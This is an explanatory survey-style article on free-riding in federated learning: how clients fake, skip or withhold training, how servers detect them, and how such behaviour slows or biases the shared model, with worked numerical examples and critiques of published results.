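# Free-Riding and Non-Cooperative Clients in Federated Learning

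## What is federated learning, and how can a client fail to do its share?

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each party keeps its records on its own machines, trains a copy of the model there and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator. The coordinator merges the changes into the shared model and sends out the new version. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google, gave the method its name and proposed it for phones, which hold photos and typed text that their owners would rather not upload. Google has since used it for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for its own keyboard. Hospitals, banks and drug companies have adopted it for records that they can't share for legal or commercial reasons.

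Federated learning depends on work that the coordinator cannot observe, and every client normally receives the same finished model. A client that does very little therefore gets the same model as one that does its full share. Such a client is called a free-rider, a term for someone who benefits from a shared good without contributing to it. *Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) took the term from peer-to-peer networks, where the problem was already familiar.

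### One round of training

The participating devices or organisations are the *clients*, the coordinator is the *server*, and the shared model is the *global model*. Training proceeds in *rounds*. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks some of the eligible clients.
2. Those clients download the current global model and a training program.
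3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the results, and may stop waiting for the slowest clients once enough have reported.
5. The server combines the results into a new global model.

The usual rule for the last step is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. The server averages the models that come back and gives each client a weight in proportion to its number of training examples:

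w′ = (n₁/n)·w₁ + (n₂/n)·w₂ + … + (nₖ/n)·wₖ

Here w′ is the new global model, w₁ to wₖ are the models that the k clients return, n₁ to nₖ are their numbers of examples, and n is the total. The same rule works on *updates*, where an update is the model a client returns minus the model it received. The server adds the weighted average of the updates to the old global model and gets the same w′.

Suppose three hospitals train a model with a single parameter, which currently stands at 10.

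| Hospital | Examples | Weight | Value after local training | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.6 | 12 | +2 | +1.2 |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | 9 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 100 | 0.1 | 16 | +6 | +0.6 |

The weighted updates add up to +1.5, so the next round starts from 11.5. With a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter. One of the small image models that McMahan and colleagues tested had about 1.66 million parameters.

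The work that clients do for the server all happens between the second and fourth columns of the table. Each client makes a set number of passes over its data, taking one training step per small batch of examples. With five passes and batches of ten, hospital A must take 300 steps in the round, B 150 and C 50. The server receives only the final result and has no record of these steps.

Clients also report their own example counts, which determine their weight in the average. If hospital C does no training, returns the value 10 unchanged and reports its true 100 examples, the new global model is 10.9. If C instead claims 1,100 examples, its unchanged value gets 55% of the weight and the model moves only to 10.45. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) uses a plain average instead, since a server can hardly check a reported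 count. This stops clients from gaining weight by inflating their counts, but it also gives small clients as much weight as large ones. In the honest version of the example, a plain average gives 12.33 because hospital C, with 100 examples, counts as much as A, with 600.

### Phones and organisations

Federated learning comes in two very different settings. In *cross-device* training, the clients are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues put the population at up to ten billion, from which the server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 per round, over 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part only once in a run. It trains only while idle, charging and on free wi-fi, so designers expect 5% or more of the clients in any round to fail or drop out. In *cross-silo* training, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are almost always reachable,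 the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round.

Most research on free-riding concerns organisations, because their incentives differ from those of phone owners. A phone's contribution is one among hundreds of thousands, and its owner may get the improved keyboard in the next software release whether or not the phone ever trained. With ten hospitals of equal size, each accounts for a tenth of the average, computing costs are significant, and the finished model may be worth money. The other members may also be competitors. Avent and colleagues describe how an honest company may hold back because its data would improve the model of a rival that contributed less.

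It is much less clear how common such behaviour is in running systems. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects at hospitals, banks, software platforms and research groups. All of them said their projects run within established relationships, under legal contracts that cover matters such as the training protocol, the expected data and penalties for breach. When they did raise fairness, they mostly meant that members with little data gain more from the model than they put in. That complaint is about honest small contributors, not clients that fake their contributions. Nakamura grants that contracts are the current safeguard but points out that they do not verify that the agreed training took place. Enforcing a penalty clause requires evidence of a breach,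 which the server as described so far does not collect.

### What the server sees

The server's limited view of clients is deliberate. McMahan and colleagues wanted the data to stay on the device and the server to discard each update after using it. They noted that the server can average updates without knowing who sent them, so clients could leave out identifying information. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. Even without it, the server has only a list of numbers from each client, their time of arrival and whatever the client reports about itself.

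The server cannot tell whether a client trained faithfully just by comparing its update with the others, because honest clients' updates differ too. In the example, hospital B moved the parameter down while A and C moved it up, though all three trained faithfully. Researchers call such data *non-IID*, short for "not independent and identically distributed". The clients' datasets differ in kind, so their updates differ. Avent and colleagues distinguish several ways the datasets can differ. The inputs may differ, as when people write the same words in different handwriting. The labels may differ in frequency, as with kangaroos, which appear in photos on few phones outside Australia. The same label may cover different inputs, since photos of parked cars in winter show snow in some places and not in others. People may attach different labels to the same input, as when they disagree about the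 sentiment of a sentence. Some clients also hold far more data than others.

Experiments often use a crude version of this. Lin and colleagues sorted a standard set of handwritten digits by label before dividing it among 100 clients, so that most clients held examples of only one digit. Honest clients' updates then differ more from one another, which makes a fake update harder to detect.

### The forms of non-cooperation

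Researchers have studied faked updates more than any other kind of failure, but a client can fall short at any stage, from applying to join to leaving.

| Form | What the client gains | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|
| Faking an update | The global model, and any reward, for almost no computing and no use of its data | An update of the right size, on time |
| Training less than agreed: fewer passes, or a fraction of the data | Most of the computing bill back | A real update, perhaps smaller or noisier than usual |
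| Skipping rounds while still receiving the model | The latest global model at no cost for that round | No update, as after a crash or a lost connection |
| Delaying | Freedom to run its own jobs first, or to hold up rivals | A late update, as from a slow machine |
| Leaving early | A model that is good enough, with no further rounds to pay for | Silence from some round onwards |
| Withholding logs | No record of how little it trained, or of how it works internally | An update without any account of the steps behind it |
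| Overstating data or hardware | A place in the training, a larger reward, or more weight in the average | A figure that it cannot check |

Some terms describe only what the server observes, not what the client intends. A *dropout* is a client that the server chose for a round but that returns nothing. A *straggler* returns its update much later than the others. *Defection*, by contrast, means that a client leaves for good because the model already serves its purpose.

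A client can fail in more than one of these ways at once. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a client trains on a small dataset but claims it is a large one to collect a bigger reward. The free-rider in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) copies a handful of examples until its dataset matches the average size, which defeats any scheme that rewards clients by data volume. Li and colleagues also describe how clients can exaggerate the computing power, bandwidth and data they promise when bidding for a place in training.

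Existing lists of client failures don't cover withheld training logs well. Li and colleagues divide broken promises into free-riding and dishonest reporting, and have no category for a client that refuses to account for its training. The closest thing to a log is a table that the server requests from every client in Nakamura's design, showing how often each weight in one layer of the model changed strongly during local training. But the client compiles the table itself, and Nakamura shows how a free-rider can forge one to match its fake update.

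### Motives, and free-riders that change their minds

Lin and colleagues name two main reasons a client might submit a fake update. It may have no usable data, because it never had any or because it worries about privacy, or it may have the data but want to save computing power. Rewards and rivalry strengthen both motives. Nakamura adds that an organisation's reasons can change during a long project, for example when its budget shrinks, its priorities shift, or a partner becomes a competitor.

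Early work by Lin and colleagues made the simplifying assumption that a free-rider free-rides in every round, reasoning that a client without data can never train. Nakamura calls this a *static* free-rider and distinguishes it from a *dynamic* free-rider, which has its own data and trains honestly at first but stops later, perhaps on and off. Because a dynamic free-rider trained honestly in earlier rounds, a server that judges clients on their whole history will keep trusting it for some time after it stops.

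Other authors divide free-riders into anonymous and selfish ones. Nakamura treats the two pairs of names as equivalent, but they match only loosely. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes anonymous from selfish free-riders by whether they have the means to train. An anonymous free-rider lacks the data or the computing power, while a selfish one has both and chooses not to use them. A selfish client can still refuse to train from the first round, which makes it static in Nakamura's sense.

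### Where free-riding ends and poisoning begins

In a poisoning attack, a client deliberately sends harmful updates or trains on doctored data because it wants the global model to fail, either in general or on chosen inputs (for example, by classifying green cars as birds). A free-rider wants the global model to work. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) defines the free-rider's goal as obtaining the model that the honest clients would have trained, so the free-rider tries to disturb the training as little as possible. It also depends on other clients being honest. Nakamura assumes that free-riders make up less than half of the clients, since with a majority of them the model would hardly improve and would not be worth obtaining.

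The difference between free-riding and poisoning matters in practice because defences against poisoning mostly look for outliers. Fraboni and colleagues argue that these defences suit free-riding poorly, since a free-rider designs its update not to be an outlier. But the distinction depends on the client's intention, which the server cannot observe. A client with no data may send random noise to appear to be training, and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that this resembles a known poisoning attack that also consists of noise. A competent free-rider will keep the noise small, but too much noise can damage the model as a poisoning attack would, even if the client intends no harm.

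Surveys classify free-riding differently. Avent and colleagues reserve "adversarial attack" for tampering meant to degrade the model, and discuss free-riding separately as a problem of incentives. Li and colleagues give it its own class, "promise breaking", next to poisoning. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) lists it among attacks on availability, and *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) rates it as an attack of medium impact and poisoning as one of high impact. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) says that free-riders degrade the global model, a stronger claim than Fraboni and colleagues' analysis supports for careful free-riders. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation* uses the term most broadly, to include a client that actively tries to derail the training. The narrower usage is better because only the intent to do harm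 distinguishes such a client from a free-rider.

Delay and absence are harder to classify. In their survey, Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list straggling and dropout in a table of attacks and label them "disruptive", while they label free-riding "exploitative" and poisoning "malicious". They note that neither straggling nor dropout is traditionally counted as an intentional attack, since weak hardware and bad connections cause both, though an adversary could also cause them on purpose. The survey is inconsistent in describing some stragglers as free-riders who stall in order to degrade the system, because by its own labels these clients would not be free-riders.

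## How does a client pass off an update it never trained, and what does that cost the others?

A server that checks only the format of an update will accept any list of numbers of the right length. A free-rider can build such a list without training, using the global model it receives each round and any old ones it has kept. Lin and colleagues considered an alternative in which a client without suitable data trains on some other dataset, but rejected it because a server with a small test set of its own would detect the resulting model's poor performance. Most of the known fakes are therefore simple arithmetic on numbers that the server sent out.

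### Unchanged models and random numbers

The simplest way for a client to fake an update is to return the global model unchanged, which Fraboni and colleagues call plain free-riding. The update is then zero for every parameter, which real training practically never produces, so the server can detect it by subtracting the global model from the returned one. Plain free-riding still matters because it is the easiest case to analyse.

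Lin and colleagues also tested an update made of random numbers, each drawn from a fixed range around zero. Such an update can have a plausible size if the free-rider has seen enough training runs to guess it, but it is unrelated to the task. In a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters, it is nearly at right angles to any honest update, whereas honest clients with similar data tend to move the model in similar directions. Its size can also reveal the fake, because honest updates shrink as the model settles, while random numbers from a fixed range stay the same size. In a handwritten-digit experiment with 100 clients, one of them a free-rider, the standard deviation (spread) of the fake update's values became indistinguishable from the honest clients' only after about round 10, even with a well-matched range.

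### Replaying the previous round

A free-rider that has kept the last two global models can subtract the older from the newer and send the difference as its update. Lin and colleagues named this the delta weights attack, and the reason it works follows from the server's own rule. Write wₜ for the global model that the server sends out in round t, and ūₜ for the average of the updates that come back in that round. The server may also multiply the average by a scaling factor s, its own learning rate. Then

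wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + s·ūₜ₋₁

and subtracting wₜ₋₁ from both sides gives

wₜ − wₜ₋₁ = s·ūₜ₋₁

The difference between the last two global models is therefore the previous round's average update, multiplied by s. Under ordinary federated averaging, s equals 1, so the fake update equals that average. In the example with three hospitals, the global model went from 10 to 11.5, so a free-rider in the following round would report +1.5. Computing this takes one subtraction per parameter, while the honest Hospital A must run 300 training steps.

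Unlike random numbers, this fake update contains real information, all of it from other clients' data, and it points in roughly the same direction as the honest updates. After the first few rounds, the global model changes only a little each time, so last round's average is still a reasonable update this round. Lin and colleagues therefore expected it to pass a server's test for a drop in accuracy.

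The fake update does leave traces. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to each client, so the fake usually has a smaller spread than a single honest update. Lin and colleagues saw this clearly when most clients held examples of only one digit. Each honest client strongly changed a different set of parameters, and the average smoothed those changes out. A scaling factor below 1 shrinks the fake further. If two free-riders replay the same round, they send identical updates. The server also holds both old models and can compute the same difference, which Nakamura uses for detection.

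Irregular participation is another sign that can expose a free-rider. Many systems pick only some clients in each round, so the last two models a free-rider received may be several rounds apart. The difference between them then covers several rounds of progress and is too large for a single round's update. When Lin and colleagues let 20 free-riders join rounds at random alongside honest clients, the fake updates had a much larger spread than the honest ones.

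### Adding noise

A free-rider can hide the most obvious of these traces by adding random noise. Fraboni and colleagues add it to the unchanged global model and call this disguised free-riding. Lin and colleagues add it to delta weights and call the attack advanced delta weights. In both cases the update is no longer exactly zero or an exact copy of another free-rider's, and the spread of its values can resemble that of an honest update.

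Noise contains no information about a dataset that nobody used. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) estimate from each update which labels the client trained on. They reason that an update made mostly of noise will point to all labels about equally, one made mostly of last round's average will point to the group's overall mix of labels, and an honest client's update should reflect its own data. They also tested a more elaborate fake, which rescales the previous average and adds noise to some of the parameters so that its length and angle match those of typical honest updates. Simple measures of size and spread often failed to distinguish this fake from honest updates, particularly when all clients held similar data.

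In that design, the server requests a table of weight changes with each update, and Nakamura's new variant forges it. The free-rider splits the last change in the global model into one small piece for each training step, adds noise to each piece, and fills in the table as it goes. The table then looks much more like an honest one, although the update still has the same direction as last round's average.

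### Training on invented data

*Deceptive Synthetic Updates* (2025) describes a newer approach that gives up the saving in computing power. The free-riders generate realistic synthetic data, train on it and send the result. Their updates come from real training, so a server looking for signs of skipped training may find none. This revives an option that Lin and colleagues rejected on the assumption that substitute data would fit the task poorly. The approach makes sense only for a client that has no usable data or doesn't want to expose what it has.

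### Why the training can still succeed

Free-riders can slow training without changing the model it eventually produces. Suppose that in the hospital example, training at A, B and C always ends at 12, 9 and 16 respectively, wherever it starts. If C keeps returning the global model unchanged, the global value goes from 10.9 in the first round to 10.99 and then 10.999. It approaches 11, the value A and B would have reached without C. If C also inflates its count to 1,100, the value goes from 10.45 in the first round to 10.70 and then 10.83, so it still approaches 11, but much more slowly.

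Fraboni and colleagues prove a general version of this. They begin with a model of what one honest client does to one parameter during local training, and they make several simplifying assumptions:

- Near its minimum, the client's loss (the measure of its errors) is a parabola. The pull towards the client's own best value, w*, is then proportional to the distance from it.
- The client estimates that pull from small batches of examples, and the error in each estimate is Gaussian (bell-shaped), with a variance that stays roughly constant during local training.
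- Training takes many small steps, so a continuous process can stand in for them.

The result is what physicists call an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which describes something that is pulled steadily towards a point while random kicks push it about. If a client starts from the global model w, it returns

w* + a·(w − w*) + noise, with a = exp(−λ·r·E·n/b)

Here λ is the learning rate, r is the steepness of the parabola, E is the number of passes over the data, n is the client's number of examples and b is the batch size. The quantity a, which lies between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the distance to the client's own best value that remains after a round of local training, so more passes or more data make it smaller.

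Now let free-riders hold a share p of all declared examples and return w unchanged. If h(w) is the average that the honest clients alone would have produced, the server computes

w′ = (1−p)·h(w) + p·w

Suppose the honest clients have reached a value that their own training no longer changes on average, so that h(w) = w. Then w′ = w whatever p is, so the free-riders don't change the value at which training settles. Fraboni and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the global models with and without free-riders tends to zero as the rounds go on, as long as at least one client is honest and honest training would converge on its own. The expected difference is an average over many runs, which vary slightly because the batches are random. The same result holds for disguised free-riders, because their noise averages out to zero, and for FedProx, a variant of federated averaging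 that penalises clients whose local models stray far from the global one.

In this theorem, training converges to the honest clients' model, which may differ from the model everyone would have had if the free-rider had done its share. In the hospital example, full cooperation leads to 11.5 and C's free-riding leads to 11. If C has no data, only time is lost, but if C withholds 100 valuable patient records, the other hospitals get a worse model, and the theorem doesn't account for that loss.

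### How much slower it gets

To calculate the delay for one parameter, suppose each round of honest training leaves 0.2 of the error, which is the distance from the final value. A free-rider returns the model unchanged, with all of the error. If free-riders have a share p of the weight in the average, the average leaves 0.2·(1−p) + p of the error. The shares in this table correspond to five honest clients and 0, 1, 5 or 45 free-riders, all declaring the same number of examples.

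| Free-riders joining five honest clients | Share p of declared examples | Error left after each round | Rounds until less than 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 56 |

Each honest client has to train in all of these rounds. At p = 0.9, the five honest clients do almost 19 times the work for the same result, which the 45 free-riders also receive. When honest training is slow, the multiplier is close to 1/(1−p). For example, if each round of honest training leaves 95% of the error, honest clients need 90 rounds on their own and 182 when free-riders account for half of the declared examples (p = 0.5).

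Fraboni and colleagues' theorems cover unchanged models, with or without noise, but not delta weights, and for delta weights the arithmetic comes out differently. Let h be the honest clients' average update in the current round, and let d₋ be the change in the global model in the previous round, which is what the free-riders send. The new change is

d = (1−p)·h + p·d₋

The same formula applies to d₋ and to each earlier round, so the global model follows a moving average of the honest updates, in which recent rounds count most and the weights add up to 1. Momentum, a standard training technique that carries part of the previous step into the next one, uses the same arithmetic. If honest progress is slow and steady, the old updates are nearly as good as new ones and the delay disappears. In the slow example with p = 0.5, the error falls below 1% after 86 rounds, slightly sooner than the 90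 that honest clients need alone. In the fast example from the table, the old updates are out of date, and the model overshoots and swings back. It stays within 1% only from round 12, compared with round 10 with unchanged models.

This calculation covers one parameter without noise, and a real network may behave less neatly. But it suggests that the harm from free-riding depends on the kind of fake update as well as the number of free-riders. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues similarly note in their survey that training still converges with delta weights, but that repeatedly returning the same global model can degrade it.

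### What happens to the randomness

A single run with free-riders produces a model that differs from the honest clients' model by some random amount. Fraboni and colleagues derive a formula for the variance of that difference and state that it always increases with the number of examples the free-riders declare. In their account, the model stays close to the honest one when free-riders declare few examples, and the variance grows without limit as their share of the declared examples approaches 100%.

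For unchanged models, this claim doesn't hold up. In the case above, where honest training leaves 0.2 of the error, the published formula gives a variance of 2.08 without free-riders, 1.95 at p = 0.5 and 6.58 at p = 0.9, in units of the noise that one round adds to the honest average, so it falls before it rises. The proof also drops a term that depends on the model in the honest-only run. That model never stops fluctuating, so the term does not go to zero as the proof requires. The noise in the honest-only run is independent of the noise in the run with free-riders, so the variance of the gap between the two models is the sum of their variances. That sum falls steadily, from 2.08 to 1.43 to 1.11 at the same three shares, because returning an unchanged model shrinks each round's noise as well as its progress. Fraboni and colleagues' loss curves fit this better than their formula does, since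 the peaks were smaller with free-riders present, which they attributed to a "regularization" effect.

The claim is right about the noise that disguised free-riders add, which enters the average with weight p and lingers longer when p is large. In the same example, a single disguised free-rider's lasting contribution to the variance is about 0.01 times the variance of the added noise at p = 0.1, 0.39 times at p = 0.5, and 5.3 times at p = 0.9. A server that limits how many examples a client can claim therefore limits this damage as well as the delay. If honest training noise and the free-riders' noise both fade as the model settles, the variance of the gap goes to zero and the honest model can be recovered exactly.

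### The first experiments

Fraboni and colleagues tested the theory with five honest clients and 1, 5 or 45 free-riders, each of which claimed to have as many examples as the average honest client. The shares in the table come from these counts, although Fraboni and colleagues describe the smallest as 15%. They trained on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Lin and colleagues also used, split among the clients both evenly and unevenly; CIFAR-10, small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 training images per client; and the works of Shakespeare, where the model predicts the next character. The free-riders returned the model unchanged, with noise added, or with three times as much noise.

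Training is random, so a small drop in accuracy could be due to chance. To measure this variation, Fraboni and colleagues ran the honest-only training 30 times from different starting points. The final accuracy with free-riders stayed within that spread, whichever type of fake update the free-riders sent and even when there were 45 of them. When free-riders declared up to half of the examples, the loss fell a little more slowly than in honest training. When they declared 90%, it fell so slowly that training did not converge in the planned number of rounds.

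The accuracy result at 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. Fraboni and colleagues point out that honest training had already reached this accuracy early on and that further rounds barely improved it, so the slow runs had time to reach the same plateau. On a task where accuracy keeps improving until the last round, the same delay would produce a worse model unless the honest clients trained for more rounds. The experiments also used small models and kept the number of honest clients fixed, so they did not test what happens when a client with useful data stops contributing it.

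### Later measurements

Recasens and colleagues used a much larger image model, with 62 million parameters, and gave their clients unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data. With one, three or five free-riders among ten clients, the global model converged more slowly than with none. They say this takes extra time and computing from the honest participants, but they only plot the effect and don't quantify it. Each free-rider also leaves one client fewer with data to contribute, so their curves combine the delay with the effect of the lost data, while Fraboni and colleagues measured the delay alone. In a run with 100 clients, Recasens and colleagues removed the free-riders that one of their detectors flagged, and the model then converged almost as it did in a run without free-riders.

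Nakamura (2026) reports accuracy when the server leaves out the updates its detector flags. One of ten clients began to free-ride in the third round, using the variant that forges the table of weight changes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.7%, against 90.3% in a run with neither free-riders nor detector. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, it was 63.7% against 62.6%. This 1.09-point gain was the largest difference in either direction, but it means little because accuracy on Adult varied by about seven points between repeated runs. Nakamura did not run the same free-rider with the detector switched off, so either the detector prevented most of the harm or there was little harm to prevent.

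A client that trains but lies about its example count can do more damage than the theorem suggests. In the experiments of *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025), the accuracy of the global model fluctuated heavily when a client misreported how much data it had, and with non-IID data it also fell. In the hospital example, if C trains honestly on its 100 examples but claims 1,100, the global model goes to 13.75 instead of 11.5, because C's unusual value of 16 now has more than half of the weight. C's false count pulls the model towards its own small dataset, whereas a free-rider that returns the model unchanged and inflates its count delays everyone.

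Some of the harm to honest clients doesn't show up in accuracy figures. Researchers at Wilfrid Laurier University, who studied attacks on the methods that score each client's contribution, warn that a hidden imbalance gradually puts contributing clients at a disadvantage. They argue that performance alone can't show whether a client has taken part honestly. Fraboni and colleagues' experiments support this argument, as the final accuracy looked normal even when 45 of the 50 clients were free-riders that had done no training.

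## What happens when clients skip rounds, leave early or slow the training down?

A client that doesn't want to train can send nothing instead of faking an update. In the hospital example, if C sends nothing, the server averages A and B alone and the model goes from 10 to 11 in one round. When C returned the model unchanged, the first round reached only 10.9. A silent client therefore holds the others back less than one that sends a fake, but its silence causes other problems, which depend heavily on which clients are silent and when.

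### What a silent client uses up

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for training on phones. Phones that are ready to train check in with the server, which picks a few hundred and has the rest check in again later.

A phone that returns nothing takes a place that could have gone to another available phone. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google's design can't add a phone once a round has begun, while Meta's equivalent system, which the paper describes, invites a replacement. The unresponsive phone has also used the server's bandwidth to download the latest global model, which it keeps. The server loses time too, because it waits for missing updates until enough others arrive or a time limit passes. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round and the work of the phones that did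 report is wasted. Under secure aggregation, a client that drops out mid-round also causes extra cryptographic work.

Operators of federated learning systems that run on phones plan for clients dropping out. Huba and colleagues saw up to 10% drop out for ordinary reasons. A consortium of ten organisations has no spare clients to replace any that leave.

### Silence that depends on the data

Random absence does fairly little harm. Suppose ten clients of equal size train a model with one parameter. Nine of them return an update of 0 and the tenth returns +10, so the average is +1. If one client drops out at random each round, the average of the remaining nine is 10/9 in nine rounds out of ten and 0 in the other, which still averages +1 over time. But if the missing client is always the one with +10, the average is 0 in every round, and the model never learns from that client's data. This is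 selection bias, where the clients that respond no longer represent the whole group.

Su, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Federated Learning in the Presence of Adversarial Client Unavailability*, worked out how much damage such silence can do. In their model, the server picks clients at random each round and each of them draws a fresh batch of data. An adversary who can see all the data and the whole history of the training then silences some of them. It may silence at most a fraction ε of the data that the server expects to sample in a round. However long training runs, no method can guarantee an error below the order of

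ε·(G² + σ²)

The error here is the squared slope of the clients' average loss at the final model, which would be zero at a minimum.

The noise in the clients' training, σ², is the variance of the gradient that a client estimates from one random batch instead of all its data, averaged over the clients.

G measures how much the clients' data disagree. Write F for the average loss, F₁, F₂ and so on for the clients' own losses, and v₁, v₂ and so on for their weights. Su and colleagues assume that, for every model,

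v₁·|∇F₁|² + v₂·|∇F₂|² + … ≤ B²·|∇F|² + G²

where ∇ stands for the slope. At the model that suits the group best, ∇F is zero, so G² limits how strongly the individual clients still pull in their own directions. If all clients hold the same kind of data, G is 0. The constant B affects how fast training runs and how much silence it can withstand, but not the size of the final error.

In the example with ten clients, the updates have a variance of 9, and silencing a tenth of the clients shifts the average by 1, so the squared error is 1, or 9 × 0.1/0.9. Su and colleagues prove a limit of the same form, (G² + σ²)·ε/(1−ε), divided by 8. If the same client returns +10 in every round, the variance comes from differences between clients and counts toward G². If a different client returns +10 each time because it drew an unusual batch, the variance counts toward σ². The adversary sees the batches before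 choosing whom to silence, so it can do damage even when all clients hold the same kind of data.

No averaging rule can remove this error. The server receives the same updates whether or not the missing clients' updates would have agreed with them, and no single model is right in both cases.

Faked updates of the kind that Fraboni and colleagues analysed slow training without shifting the point where it settles. Silence can do more harm because of whose update is missing. Su and colleagues' server keeps each client's weight fixed, so a silent client counts exactly like one that returns the global model unchanged. But Fraboni and colleagues' theorem adds free-riders to a complete set of honest clients, so each step is shorter and still points the same way. Selective silence removes honest updates, and the remaining ones move the model towards a different point. A client that has useful data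 and fakes its updates causes the same kind of shift, as hospital C did by free-riding.

The formula describes a worst case. A client that skips rounds to save money sees only its own data and can't pick the most damaging moment for the group. It can still cause bias unintentionally, for example if a hospital skips training when it is busiest, during an epidemic.

Su and colleagues tested a harsh version on CIFAR-10. The server invited ten of 100 clients in each round, and the adversary silenced up to eight of them, choosing clients whose training had changed most in a trial run. Their fixed-weight rule did better than ordinary federated averaging, and much better than several defences against corrupted updates. Those defences limit the influence of unusual updates, which doesn't help when a client sends no update. The theory doesn't cover this test. It requires √ε·B to be below 0.8, and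 since B is at least 1, ε must be below 0.64. The test used an ε of 0.8. The journal version, *Federated Learning Under Adversarial Silence Attacks*, calls the threat "client silence attacks".

Absence among honest clients also gives dishonest ones more weight. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a formula for this. If f of N clients are dishonest and take part with probability p_D, while honest ones take part with probability p_H, the dishonest share of a round is about

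f·p_D / (f·p_D + (N−f)·p_H)

If 10 of 100 clients are dishonest and join half of the rounds, while the honest clients join a tenth, the dishonest clients send about 36% of the updates. The formula is about clients that may send anything, but it applies equally to free-riders, which can join often because their updates take almost no computation to make.

### What absence costs in experiments

Models still train well when clients miss rounds at random and hold fairly similar data. In *Keep It Simple* (2023), one client at a time skipped rounds at random. Accuracy barely changed when that client took part in 75% of the rounds. At 25%, accuracy fell by less than 15% when the most important client was the one skipping, and by less than 5% for each of two others.

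Targeted absence does somewhat more damage. In *DROPFL*, a 2024 conference paper, Qian, Shen and colleagues simulated an attacker who blocks the uploads of a few clients after they have trained. The attacker either blocked these clients every time, blocked them at random to be less conspicuous, or blocked those with the most valuable data first. It judged value by estimating each client's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of the average improvement a member brings to every possible group of the others. With strongly non-IID data, the value-based attack cut accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. On handwritten digits, the random and value-based attacks both increased the number of rounds needed to reach 90% accuracy.

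Average accuracy over all classes can hide much larger losses on a single class. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker on the network, such as someone who controls a router. The attacker joins the training as a client to receive each global model. It scores the other clients by how much the model improves on one chosen class in the rounds they take part in, then blocks those with the highest scores. Encryption doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker never needs to read an update. In a text classification task, blocking five clients cut accuracy on the chosen class from 87% to 17%. The server can defend itself by using the same scores to invite high-scoring clients more often, which raised accuracy on that class to 96%. If five clients hold most of the data from which a model learns a class, they would do the same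 damage by choosing to skip rounds.

The timing of a client's participation also affects the final model. In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) ran 20-round trainings with four to ten clients on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photos with 100 classes. The client with the most data took part in only two rounds, at the start, middle or end. The model improved while that client was present and lost the improvement within a few rounds after it left. Two rounds at the end therefore helped the final model more than two at the start. A server that rewards clients by the number of rounds attended would give the same reward in both cases.

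Stricker and colleagues also found that a missing client can make the model look better than it is. In cross-silo training, clients often test the model on their own data, so when a client drops out, its test data is lost too. On CIFAR-10, the F1-score was higher without the missing client's test data. On CIFAR-100, the scores with and without it were similar, except when the clients held very different classes. A consortium that used such scores to decide whether to deploy a model would overestimate the model's performance.

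The client that dropped out could still use the finished model with little loss if other clients held similar data. If not, the model performed noticeably worse for it than for the other clients. This suggests that clients with common data have the most to gain from skipping and do the least harm when they are absent. A client with rare data does more harm by leaving, but it also hurts itself if it still needs the final model.

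### Leaving with a model that is good enough

A client that already has what it needs has no such reason to stay. Han, Patel and colleagues (2023) model this decision in *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning*. Each client wants a model whose loss on its own data is below some threshold, and gains nothing from further improvement. Each round lowers the client's utility by a fixed amount, which is small compared with the value of a satisfactory model. At the start of each round, the client receives the new global model and tests it. The server can't take back a model it has already sent, so the client's best choice is to stay until the first model that meets its threshold, then leave for good.

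If every model that satisfies one client also satisfies another, the second client can leave without changing the outcome. Otherwise, a departure can do harm, as in this two-parameter example adapted from Han and colleagues. Client 1's loss is y and client 2's loss is x − y, and neither loss can fall below zero. Training starts at x = 2, y = 1, and each client leaves when its loss falls to 0.1.

Client 1's loss falls as y decreases, while client 2's loss falls as x decreases or y increases. Under plain averaging, their opposing updates to y cancel out and only x falls. When x reaches 1.1, client 2's loss is down to 0.1 and it leaves. Client 1 then trains alone until y reaches 0.1, when it is satisfied too. The final model, x = 1.1 and y = 0.1, puts client 2's loss back at its starting value of 1.0, even though a model that suits both clients exists. Han and colleagues prove that any method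 that gives all clients equal weight can fail in this way, whatever its step size.

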